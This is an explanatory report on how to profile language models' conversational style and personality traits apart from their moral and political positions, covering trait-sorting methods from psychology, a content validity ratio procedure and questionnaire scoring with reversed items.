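# Measuring the personality and style of language models separately from their moral positions

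## What is measured, and why moral positions are kept apart

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Some models are chatty, some are terse, and some put everything in bullet points. They also differ in what they treat as right or wrong. A method for describing how a model talks needs to avoid measuring its moral views as well, which is difficult because the same sentences express both.

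Suppose a user writes that their father is dying and has asked whether the user's brother has forgiven him. The brother has not. May the user say that he has? A model might give any of these four answers:

| | Warm | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| The lie is permissible | "I'm so sorry. What a hard thing to be asked. I think you can tell him yes: it will comfort him, and it harms nobody." | "Yes. It will comfort him, and it harms nobody." |
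| The lie is wrong | "I'm so sorry. What a hard thing to be asked. I don't think you should, though: he is trusting you to tell him the truth." | "No. He is trusting you to tell him the truth." |

In each row, the verdict and the reason stay the same and only the tone changes. Tone is part of style, which also includes an answer's length, wording and formatting, but not what it asserts or recommends. In each column, the tone stays the same and the moral position changes. A moral position is a judgement about what is right, wrong, permitted or owed. This report groups political stances, such as a view on immigration or taxes, with moral positions because they raise the same difficulty for measurement.

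A personality trait is a tendency to behave in a recognisable way across many situations. One warm answer about a dying father is poor evidence of a trait, because almost anyone would be warm in that situation. If the same model is also warm when asked about a broken dishwasher and a spreadsheet formula, that is better evidence. Taste is what a model prefers among options when no option is morally better. The table has no example of taste, but one would be if the user later asked for a poem to read at the funeral and the model kept picking plain poems over ornate ones.

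The persona is the character a model presents in conversation, and it covers all of this, including moral positions. Developers and users can ask for a particular persona, such as a pirate or a strict tutor. The default persona is the one a model shows when no one asks for another.

Companies often use "personality" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, equates it with the style and tone of a model's responses. The difference between a style and a trait matters in practice. In an example from OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personality presets, a user who has chosen the Friendly preset and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs gets working code without the usual conversational manner. Someone who judged the model by that reply alone would miss its friendliness.

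A valid warmth scale should give the two warm answers in the table the same score, even though they contradict each other. If the answer that forbids the lie scores higher because the scorer disapproves of lying, the scale is partly measuring agreement with the scorer.

### Where the default persona comes from

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting a forum argument well requires some grasp of how different people write and what they want, so the model learns to imitate many characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author who has to understand the people in a story. After pretraining, the model can continue a text in almost any voice and has no settled voice of its own.

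Post-training gives the model a character, called the Assistant. Developers use dialogues between a user and the Assistant to adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: training on example conversations that people have selected, reinforcement learning from human feedback (developers train a reward model on people's preferences among answers, then use its scores to train the chat model), and training against a written specification of good behaviour.

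Marks and colleagues think of post-training as refining a single character, including its personality traits, sense of humour, preferences, beliefs and goals. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, there is little reason to assume that training which changes a model's tone will leave the rest of the character unchanged.

Default personas seem to differ between models. Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta). They asked each model the same 240 questions five times, four times with a bland instruction such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no instruction. They then compared the model's average internal activity over the 1,200 answers with its activity when it was acting out each of 240 traits. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive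 and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. These models are well behind the current frontier, but the finding gives some reason to expect that comparing models' manner would reveal differences. "Generous" was also close to the default for Qwen and Llama, and "petty" was far from it for Gemma and Llama. Those words express moral praise and blame, unlike "methodical", and the trait list didn't separate moral traits from traits of manner.

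The default character is also not entirely fixed. The models kept to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but tended to drift from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. The question about the dying father might have the same effect.

Work on this scale depends on judge models, language models that score or compare the answers of other models. In a related part of the study, Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, among them editor, jester and oracle, and collected 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 per model. That is too many for people to read, so a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, sorted the answers by whether the model being tested had taken on the role fully, somewhat or not at all.

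One of the 240 questions was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The researchers chose it because an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently. But any answer also contains an opinion about taking credit, so a judge model rating acerbity could easily score harsh condemnation of a wrong as a sign of a harsh personality.

### How psychology divided personality from character

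Psychologists faced a version of this problem with people about a century ago. According to Fleeson, in *Is Morality the Dark Matter of Personality Psychology?*, "character" was once a strong competitor to "personality" as the name of their field, and at the start of the twentieth century studying personality meant studying good and virtuous personality. The terms were still unsettled when McDougall wrote *Of the Words Character and Personality*. He welcomed a new quarterly whose editor had chosen "Charakter" as the German title, but found that the literal translation, "Character", could hardly stand alone as the title of the English edition.

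Allport (1927), in *Concepts of Trait and Personality*, separated "personality devaluated" from "personality evaluated", and kept the word "character" for the latter. His reason was largely practical. The same behaviour may be moral in one place or period and immoral in another, so a test of morality brings in "an extra and uncertain variable". His example was a test of a child's knowledge of right and wrong. Other researchers had found that children seemed to follow different codes at home, at school, at Sunday school and at the club, so it was unclear which code the tester should use. Allport concluded that judgements of character had no place in purely psychological method.

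In 1936 Allport and Henry Odbert applied this thinking to the dictionary. They went through an unabridged Webster's and pulled out 17,953 words that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, describe the four groups into which they sorted them:

- stable traits, such as sociable, aggressive and fearful (4,504 words)
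- temporary states, moods and activities, such as afraid, rejoicing and elated (4,541 words)
- evaluations of a person's conduct or reputation, such as excellent, worthy and irritating (5,226 words)
- everything else, including physical characteristics and talents (3,682 words)

*Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023) recounts that they suggested cutting the list to a workable size by keeping only words for real and stable tendencies. This excluded value judgements, the largest group. Calling someone "worthy" presupposes that the person has some qualities without specifying which, and calling a model's answer "good" has the same problem.

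When three other editors tried the sorting, their average agreement was only about 47%. Allport and Odbert also accepted that a word could change groups. *Scrutinizing the Criteria for Character Strengths* (Stahlmann and Ruch, 2020) quotes a passage in which they allow that a person may adopt an ethical ideal as a guiding principle, and that the word for it then becomes the name of a true trait. Honesty is an obvious candidate. Both honesty and agreeableness are also hard to classify in language models.

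The dictionary work is based on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the personality differences that matter most in people's dealings with each other end up as words in their language. If so, a dictionary is a reasonable place to look for a complete list of traits. Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 or so trait words to 35 variables, and others then ran factor analyses on ratings of people. Factor analysis finds which ratings rise and fall together and replaces them with a few broad dimensions. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples and found five recurring dimensions. These are the Big Five: extraversion (talkative, energetic), agreeableness (good-natured, cooperative), conscientiousness (orderly, dependable), emotional stability (calm, not easily upset), and a fifth that researchers first called culture and later intellect or openness. John and colleagues stress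 that each dimension summarises many narrower traits. Many studies of language models borrow the Big Five, though it is doubtful how well a questionnaire for humans suits a model.

The choice of trait words affects which factors appear. In *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, Saucier (1997) had fifteen judges classify 500 familiar English adjectives as dispositions, states, social evaluations or terms for appearance. He then analysed 700 people's ratings of themselves and 201 ratings of acquaintances. He found the Big Five when he included only dispositions, or only dispositions and states. The wider range of words produced two more stable factors, one for attractiveness and one resembling what earlier researchers had called negative valence, with words such as "evil" and "vicious". Saucier's raters were describing people, so the result may not carry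 over exactly to models, but it suggests that including words of praise and blame in a trait list for models could by itself produce a good-to-bad dimension.

The table of four answers involves two moral judgements: the model's own judgement about the lie, and the judgement a reader might make of the model for its answer ("how callous", "how honest"). Allport excluded the reader's kind but was tentatively willing to treat a person's own values as the core of their personality. A profile of manner has to leave out both. There is some precedent for leaving out a person's own views. Saucier notes that the psychologist Hans Eysenck kept attitudes out of his set of variables. Lewis Goldberg, whose work did much to establish the Big Five, included a few, among them the word "conservative", and a researcher who reuses such a list on a language model will have a political item in a personality test.

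Some psychologists think the separation was a mistake, or at least went too far. Nilsson (2014), in *A non-reductive science of personality, character, and well-being*, finds it plausible that some of the characteristics most relevant to moral behaviour are so value-laden that nothing neutral would remain if the value were removed. Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman brought character back into research in 2004 with a catalogue of strengths that they held to be morally valued in their own right. Stahlmann and Ruch tested that claim on 230 German-speaking laypeople, mostly students, who read very short stories about people acting on each strength. Even when the story left the consequences open, the participants gave moral credit to every strength, including humour, zest and curiosity, which other writers had doubted were moral qualities.

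If readers give moral credit for a sense of humour, they can still draw moral conclusions about a model from a list of purely stylistic traits. Separating the two may still be possible. Honesty was among the strengths that participants valued most, so moral value seems to come in degrees, and a profile can start with the traits that carry the least of it.

### What a separate measurement is for

The most common use of these measurements is comparing models. A company that wants a patient tutor, or a brisk assistant for its engineers, would want to know which models have those traits. A patience score that rises whenever a model shares the scorer's politics would not help the company choose.

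A profile can also reveal that a model has changed from one version to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it switched off the popular GPT-4o, and many users disliked the new model's cooler, more businesslike tone. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* reports that the backlash forced the company to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. Users noticed that change without any measurement, but smaller changes are easier to miss, and developers can't learn from complaints how large a shift was or which traits moved. OpenAI now lets users adjust the model's manner, and its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains how to turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji up or down while keeping the same capabilities.

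Another use of these measurements is to tell a change of manner from a change of values, which is probably the most important use and certainly the hardest. The complaints about GPT-5 concerned its tone and leave open whether its moral judgements had changed too. A cooler model might take the same moral positions as its predecessor, or it might differ on what it owes a user in distress. Developers do write down guidance on the two separately. An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, covered conversational style under "Be approachable" and the limits on harm under "Stay in bounds", though both sets of guidance shape the same model.

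If a developer records a warmth score and moral verdicts separately for each version of a model, they can see which changed. A new version might be less warm but give the same answer about the dying father, or it might be equally warm and give the opposite answer. A user who judges the model by its tone would have no reason to suspect the second change.

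## Sorting traits into stylistic, moral and mixed

To measure a model's style separately from its moral positions, a developer first has to decide whether each proposed trait, such as warmth, is stylistic. It is best to do this before writing any questions, because once a questionnaire has an "honesty" scale, someone will want to report the score even if honesty isn't a stylistic trait.

A trait can be stylistic, such as "uses bullet points", moral, such as "cheats people", or mixed, as many ordinary personality words are. One person's hunch is not a reliable way to sort traits. When other editors repeated Allport and Odbert's sorting of dictionary words, they agreed less than half the time. A set of questions that several people can ask about each trait would help.

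### Preference, convention and moral imperative

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking young children about misbehaviour. He thought they could already tell a moral rule, such as not hitting people, from a social convention, such as not wearing pyjamas to school. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier held that small children treat all rules alike, as things that adults impose.

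According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, his test uses several features that philosophers had proposed as marks of moral judgement. A researcher tells a child about someone pushing a schoolmate off a swing and asks whether that was wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country or at another time. The child is also asked why it is wrong.

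Children typically said that pushing, hitting and stealing would be wrong wherever they happened, even if the head teacher allowed them, and gave the harm as the reason. They said that chewing gum in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, and they talked about rules, expectations and punishment. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday. In *Social Domain Theory*, which is also the name of this line of research, Larry Nucci, one of Turiel's collaborators, quotes a four-year-old girl. She said that hitting hard would be wrong even without a rule, "because he could get hurt and start to cry", but that being noisy would be all right if there were no rule against it.

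Adults make similar distinctions about their own opinions. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) divides attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. People regard a preference as a matter of taste and don't mind when others differ. They tie a convention to a particular group or authority. For example, Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but acceptable in Britain. They see a moral imperative as true everywhere, whatever the authorities say, and are much less tolerant of people who disagree. Moral conviction is the belief that one's attitude reflects fundamental right and wrong. Across 21 issues in three studies, it correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally applicable.

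Skitka and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people whether they hold a view as a moral one, rather than decide in advance which topics are moral. Some people's views on abortion are moral convictions, while others' are closer to personal preference or loyalty to a church. Attitudes can also change category. Smoking was mostly a matter of preference two generations ago, but many people now see it in moral terms.

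### Questions for a rater

With a little adaptation, this research gives a rater five questions to ask about a trait:

- Would it be fine for another model to have the opposite trait?
- If the developer told the model to do the opposite, would that make the opposite acceptable?
- Would your answers be the same in another country, or for another company's model?
- If someone objected to the trait, what reason would they give?
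- On a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly does your view of the trait reflect your core moral beliefs?

"Uses emoji" is a stylistic trait. Another model could do without them, a developer could switch them off, and an office in a more formal country might want to. People who object to emoji find them childish or distracting. "Invents sources" is a moral trait, since a developer's permission wouldn't make it acceptable and people object because it deceives those who rely on the answer.

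Raters need to know that "moral" here means "related to morality", not "morally good", so cruelty is as much a moral trait as kindness. They should also ignore how much they care about a trait. Skitka and colleagues warn against using importance as a stand-in for moral conviction. A user can badly want shorter answers, for example, without thinking that long ones are morally wrong.

Turiel designed his questions for actions, and Skitka's group designed theirs for attitudes, so using them on a language model's traits is an extrapolation. Answers to different questions about the same behaviour can also conflict. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, American college students thought a breach of etiquette was wrong whatever the authorities said, but didn't think it would be wrong everywhere. Etiquette is close to conversational manner, so raters of a model's manner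 will probably give some answers like this. The safest course is to call such a trait mixed. Researchers still dispute whether Turiel's questions identify moral judgements. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, replaced playground offences with adult ones such as whipping and slavery, and people's answers differed a good deal from the expected pattern. Other researchers have criticised their methods.

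The sorting also depends on who does the rating. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and Americans in Chicago about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Hindus considered it a serious moral offence, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel's group replied that the two sides disagreed about the facts, because the Indian participants believed the fish would harm the widow by arousing her desires and leading her to offend her husband's spirit. Jonathan Haidt then tried stories designed to be harmless, such as one about a family eating their own dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poorer Brazilian city, were more likely to treat these as moral offences than people in Philadelphia, and social class made a bigger difference than location.

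Ten engineers from one company would probably classify too many traits as stylistic. All ten might consider swearing a matter of taste, for example, but many users would disagree. The panel that sorts the traits should include people of different ages, classes, religions and politics.

### Hard cases

"Honest" is one of the easier traits to classify. Most people would think it wrong for a model to deceive its users even if the developer had approved the deception, and they would cite harm or the users' right to the truth. People disagree about when a lie is permissible, as with the dying father, but that is a moral disagreement. So "honest" describes a moral trait, even though people commonly use the word to describe someone's personality.

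The well-known personality model in Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* has six factors. Five resemble the Big Five to varying degrees, and the sixth is Honesty-Humility. People who score high on it avoid manipulating others for personal gain, feel little temptation to break rules, care little for luxury and don't think they deserve special status. Its four narrower scales are Sincerity, Fairness, Greed Avoidance and Modesty. Fairness concerns fraud and corruption, and has no stylistic part to separate out. Modesty can show in how a person talks, but Lee and Ashton define its low end as believing oneself entitled to privileges that others lack, which is a view about what one is owed. It seems best to leave the whole factor out of a stylistic profile.

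Heckman (2022) explains that the theory behind the HEXACO personality model divides its six factors into two groups. Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Openness describe how much people engage with social life, work and ideas, while Honesty-Humility, Emotionality and Agreeableness describe forms of altruism. A developer looking for stylistic traits should probably start with the engagement group.

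The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (roughly, cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities* describes what they share as a socially destructive character, with tendencies towards grandiosity, coldness, manipulation and aggression. The three traits are close to the opposite of Honesty-Humility. In a sample of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) found that Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.72 with psychopathy, −0.57 with Machiavellianism and −0.53 with narcissism. *The dark core and honesty-humility* (2025), a study of 677 people, found an almost perfect relationship between Honesty-Humility and what the three traits have in common, but also some evidence that the two are distinct.

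Psychopathy, one of the Dark Triad traits, belongs with the moral traits. *Once an Impression Manager, Always an Impression Manager?* reproduces a questionnaire item for it, "I tend to be unconcerned with the morality of my actions", which doesn't belong in a measure of style. Scorers looking for Dark Triad traits can also misjudge a blunt model if they treat coldness as a sign of a dark personality. For example, "No. He is trusting you to tell him the truth" is a cold answer to someone whose father is dying, but it is also a scrupulous one.

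Agreeableness is partly a matter of style and partly a moral trait. In Lee and Ashton's version it consists of Patience, Gentleness, Flexibility and Forgivingness. Patience, which means staying calm and not getting angry, translates fairly well into a tone of voice. Gentleness is reluctance to judge people harshly, so a model that condemns someone for taking credit for a colleague's work would score lower because of its moral verdict. Flexibility includes going along with other people's suggestions even when they are unreasonable. In a model, that could mean accepting a clumsy title for a report or helping with something harmful because the user insisted.

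Warmth has a similar problem, because research on first impressions has often used the word to cover both friendliness and good intentions, including honesty and fairness. A friendly person can still be dishonest. Goodwin (2015), in *Moral Character in Person Perception*, reviews evidence that moral character and social warmth convey different information about a person, and that morality has more influence on the overall impression. A rater who takes "warm" to mean "well-intentioned" is rating a moral trait. The description "uses sympathetic and affectionate wording" suits a style profile much better.

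Caution is hard to classify because it depends on what the model is being cautious about. The nearest scale in Lee and Ashton's inventory is Prudence, a tendency to deliberate carefully and restrain impulses. A cautious model might add caveats to a recipe, ask what the user meant before answering, or refuse to explain how to pick a lock. The refusal involves a judgement about what is permitted, but the caveats usually don't. Hedging and refusing can also occur separately, since one model could hedge every sentence while explaining how to pick the lock and another could refuse without any caveats.

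In Lee and Ashton's scheme, flattery is a mark of low Sincerity because low scorers flatter people, or pretend to like them, to get favours. The moral objection is to the pretence and the motive. Writing "What a great question!" before a spreadsheet formula is a verbal habit, perhaps an irritating one. Telling a user that a weak business plan is brilliant, shortly before they put their savings into it, is a deception that could do real damage. There is good reason to avoid the word "flattering", since it describes both.

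Some tastes are also hard to sort. A model that keeps suggesting vegetarian recipes may have a simple preference for them, as another model might for pasta, or it may have a moral objection to eating meat. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* points out that arguments against eating animals often appeal to the animals' rights and welfare, while arguments in favour appeal to convention. The recipes alone don't show which attitude the model has, if either.

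### What rewording removes

The moral part of a trait is often in its name, and a description of observable behaviour leaves it out. For example, "is honest" can become "states its confidence in numbers". A model that writes that there's a 70% chance the dishwasher's pump has failed is no more or less honest than one that writes that it's probably the pump. A developer could ask for either style, and a scorer can count the numbers without knowing how dishwashers work.

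However, the new item no longer measures honesty. A model can attach "95% sure" to something it has made up, or put numbers on everything and be wrong about most of it. A high score is therefore not evidence of honesty, and treating it as such brings back the moral content that the rewording removed. The published profile should name the behaviour, "numerical confidence", rather than call it "candour" or "transparency".

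Some traits lose more meaning than others when they are reworded in morally neutral terms. "Is playful" loses little when it becomes "makes jokes and plays with words", but "is kind" loses most of its meaning when it becomes "opens with a sentence of sympathy". "Is manipulative" has no obvious neutral version, because "appeals to the user's emotions" describes both a con artist and a good friend. If a rewording leaves out what made the trait worth measuring, it's better to measure the trait itself in a separate moral test.

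### A worked sort

To turn the raters' labels into decisions, a developer can borrow a method that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for choosing test questions. Lawshe had a panel of experts say whether each item was essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio summarises how many chose "essential". Here the panel chooses between "purely stylistic", "mixed" and "moral", and the ratio summarises how many chose "purely stylistic". If N is the number of raters and n is the number who chose that label, the ratio is

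(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every rater calls a trait purely stylistic, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If nine out of ten raters do, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how high the ratio must be before chance is an unlikely explanation for the raters' agreement. They treated each rater as tossing a fair coin and looked for the smallest majority that would occur no more than 5% of the time. With ten raters, that majority is nine. Nine or more would agree by chance about 1.1% of the time, and eight or more about 5.5%. Panels of five, six or seven must be unanimous. A panel of thirteen needs only ten, the same as a panel of twelve, so adding the thirteenth rater makes it easier for a good trait to pass.

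The following results are invented, but they show how a sort of twelve traits might go.

| Trait | Purely stylistic | Mixed | Moral | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bullet points | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Keep |
| Writes long answers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Keep |
| Playful | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Keep |
| States its confidence in numbers | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Keep |
| Formal | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Reword and try again |
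| Warm | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.0 | Split |
| Favours vegetarian recipes | 4 | 5 | 1 | −0.2 | Drop |
| Cautious | 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.4 | Split |
| Agreeable | 2 | 7 | 1 | −0.6 | Split |
| Flattering | 1 | 6 | 3 | −0.8 | Split, and report the moral part apart |
| Honest | 0 | 2 | 8 | −1.0 | Leave to a moral test |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 | Leave to a moral test |

"Formal" may have failed because two raters were thinking of cases like calling an elderly stranger by their first name, which they considered disrespectful. Genareo (2023), in a practical guide to the ratio, recommends leaving raters space for written comments, which would show whether this was the problem. If so, "uses long words and avoids contractions" might pass. A new panel should rate this wording, since the original raters would remember what it was meant to fix.

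The nine-out-of-ten cutoff is stricter than it needs to be to rule out guessing, since raters have three labels and someone guessing evenly would choose "purely stylistic" only a third of the time. This strictness seems reasonable because letting a moral trait into the profile is worse than losing a stylistic one. Still, a developer who starts with a hundred candidate traits would expect about one to pass even if every rater decided whether to choose "purely stylistic" by tossing a coin. A panel of like-minded people can also agree unanimously and be wrong, and no cutoff can detect that.

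The ratio also doesn't distinguish mixed traits from moral ones. A trait that no rater calls purely stylistic scores −1, whether the raters call it wholly moral or mixed. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at all three counts.

### What to do with a mixed trait

Splitting a mixed trait is the best option when its parts can vary independently. One way to test this is to try writing an answer that has one part without the other. This is easy for warmth, as the four answers about the dying father show. "Cautious" splits into "adds caveats" and "refuses risky requests", and "agreeable" splits into a calm tone and a readiness to give way. The stylistic half goes back to the panel and has to pass as a new trait.

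Dropping a mixed trait makes sense when the profile loses little information without it. A developer who wants to know a model's taste in food can ask about pasta and rice and omit meat, since answers about meat may also reflect moral views on eating animals.

Some mixed traits are too important to drop, even though they can't be completely split into stylistic and moral parts. For example, many users will want to know whether a model praises bad work. The score for such a trait can appear under its own name next to the profile, as long as nobody averages it into a stylistic scale. Developers who use an existing list of traits should be especially careful, because some of the axes that researchers use to compare models' answers mix style and ethics.

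### The objection from virtue ethics

Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that begins with what a good person is like rather than which acts are permitted. Someone in this tradition might reject any attempt to sort traits into stylistic and moral ones. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, counted friendliness and wit as virtues along with courage and justice. A tactful person notices that her friend is embarrassed, sees what he needs to hear, and says it in a way he can bear. How she speaks is part of what makes the act good, not a pleasant tone added after she has reached the right verdict. On this view, character can't be divided into style and morals, so a profile of someone's "purely stylistic" traits describes something external to their character. Stahlmann and Ruch found that people give moral credit even for humour, which suggests that ordinary people judge character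 partly as virtue ethicists do.

Someone who defends sorting traits this way can accept most of this and still argue that a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Skitka and colleagues concede that the border between morality and convention isn't perfectly sharp, but point out that children as young as 39 months can tell the two apart. Nucci gives the example of queuing for cinema tickets, a convention that much of the world does without. Where people do queue, it is how they take turns, so pushing in is unfair as well as rude. This is a good reason to call queuing mixed, but not to abandon the distinction between fairness and etiquette.

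Suppose a user writes that his dog died this morning and asks how to cancel its insurance. One model replies "Great question!" with a paw-print emoji, then gives four correct steps. Another says it's sorry about the dog and gives the same four steps. Neither expresses a moral judgement, but the first reply is callous, as a virtue ethicist would say, and describing it as "high in emoji" would miss that.

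Emoji use is still a stylistic trait. If the same model puts emoji in its advice about dishwashers and spreadsheets, nobody has a moral reason to object, and the developer could easily turn them off. Failing to drop them for a grieving man is a failure of tact, which is a mixed trait. A developer could count emoji across ordinary requests for the profile, and report separately how much the model's manner changes when a user is upset. The two results can differ, since a model might use emoji everywhere except with bereaved users, or never use them and still answer the grieving man with nothing but four steps.

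The sort therefore passes this test, but the drawback raised in the objection is real. A profile of only stylistic traits leaves out tact and kindness, which may matter more than any of the remaining traits to someone choosing a tutor for an anxious child. A clean sort of the words also doesn't show that the qualities are separate in the model, and there is evidence that tastes and morals affect each other in training.

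## Asking the model about itself with questionnaires

A developer with a list of stylistic traits still has to measure how strongly a model shows each one. The easiest way is to ask the model to describe itself. Researchers call the answers self-report. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to study people this way, and many researchers have borrowed them to profile language models. The method produces scores quickly, but several studies from 2026 suggest that the scores are of little use for learning how models differ.

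### Giving the questionnaire

A questionnaire consists of items, which are short statements such as "I am the life of the party", and a scale for rating them, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A careful procedure for a language model goes like this:

1. Choose items that make sense for a model. "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items didn't suit models well enough, though adapted versions could.
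2. Word about half the items so that agreeing means having less of the trait. A playfulness scale might pair "I make jokes" with "I leave jokes out of my answers".
3. Put each item in a new conversation. Earlier researchers often gave a model the whole questionnaire at once, and according to Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, this skewed the results because each answer built on the one before.
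4. Show the scale and require one of its options as the answer. Some researchers let the model write its choice, while others read off the probability it gives to each option.
5. Ask again with the options in the opposite order. Zheng et al. (2025), in *LMLPA*, cite work by Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli in which changing the order was enough to change a model's personality scores.
6. Repeat everything several times, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random and may answer differently on the next run.
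7. Turn the answers round for the reversed items, so that a high number always means more of the trait, and take the average.

Asking forty items in two orders, ten times each, takes 800 short conversations per model, which is not many for this kind of research.

Reversing the scale and reversing the items correct for different habits. Reversing the scale shows whether a model favours whichever option comes last. It doesn't show whether the model favours agreement, because the model can pick "agree" wherever that option appears. Developers need reversed items to detect that habit.

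### Working out a score by hand

Suppose a developer gives a four-item playfulness scale to two models. The items and answers here are invented.

| Item | Direction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I make jokes | Forward | 5 | 4 |
| I play with words | Forward | 4 | 3 |
| I keep to a matter-of-fact tone | Reversed | 3 | 2 |
| I leave jokes out of my answers | Reversed | 4 | 3 |

Model A looks much more playful than Model B on the two forward items, averaging 4.5 to Model B's 3.5, but the difference comes from Model A's habit of agreeing. It also agreed that it leaves jokes out of its answers. To score the reversed items, the developer subtracts each answer from 6, which turns Model A's 3 and 4 into 3 and 2. Its average over all four items is then (5 + 4 + 3 + 2)/4 = 3.5. Model B's average is (4 + 3 + 4 + 3)/4, also 3.5, so the two models are equally playful.

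A habit like this is a response bias, a way of answering that shifts scores whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas for separating it from the trait. If F is the average raw answer to the forward items, R is the average raw answer to the reversed items and the midpoint of the scale is 3, then

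trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A trait moves F and R in opposite directions and a bias moves them in the same direction, so the difference between F and R reflects the trait and their sum reflects the bias. Model A has an F of 4.5 and an R of 3.5, which gives a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 1. Model B has an F of 3.5 and an R of 2.5, which gives the same trait score and no bias.

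The bias cancels out of an ordinary average only if half the items are reversed. With three forward items and one reversed, a bias of one point would raise the score by half a point. With no reversed items, it would raise the score by the full point and nobody could detect it.

Even a balanced scale can mislead if the bias is extreme. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait score of exactly 3, which looks like moderate playfulness, but its answers contain no information about playfulness. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item in a 300-item questionnaire. Publishing the bias next to the trait score would help readers spot such cases.

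### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues give the most thorough defence of the method in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

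To get a spread of answers from each model, the researchers asked it to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies, with details such as "I like to remodel homes". They combined these with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options, which made 1,250 versions of the test. Each model answered 419 items in every version, for a total of 523,750 answers, and saw only one item at a time.

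The researchers then checked whether prompts that made a model score high on a trait, such as extraversion, in the long questionnaire also made it score high on that trait in the short one. The average correlation across the five traits was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. A good test should also distinguish between traits, so extraversion scores in one questionnaire should correlate much more strongly with extraversion scores in the other than with agreeableness scores. The researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40 between those correlations. The gap was 0.48 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

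Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, did badly. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 0.82 for the chat version. Larger chat models generally did better than smaller ones.

This is good evidence that a capable model can understand a personality questionnaire and answer it in a consistent character. It is weaker evidence about the model's default persona, because the prompts assigned the characters. GPT-4o's scores on the two tests may have correlated because it played the same character on both, such as a sociable home remodeller or a shy aquarium owner.

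Another defence is to keep the personality test but change its items. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that uses scenarios instead of general statements about oneself. To give an invented example, a test might describe a friend who cancels dinner at the last minute and ask how to reply, instead of asking the model to rate the statement "I am easygoing". Chatbots often get requests for advice like this, so the item suits them better than one about parties.

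Scenarios can mislead too. The friend who cancels may have broken a promise, so a stern reply could reflect a moral judgement as easily as a stern manner. If the easygoing reply is always option A, a model that tends to pick A will look easygoing. Meyer and colleagues found the same kind of bias when a model chose between gambles, so having the model make a choice doesn't remove this bias unless the test also varies which label goes with which choice.

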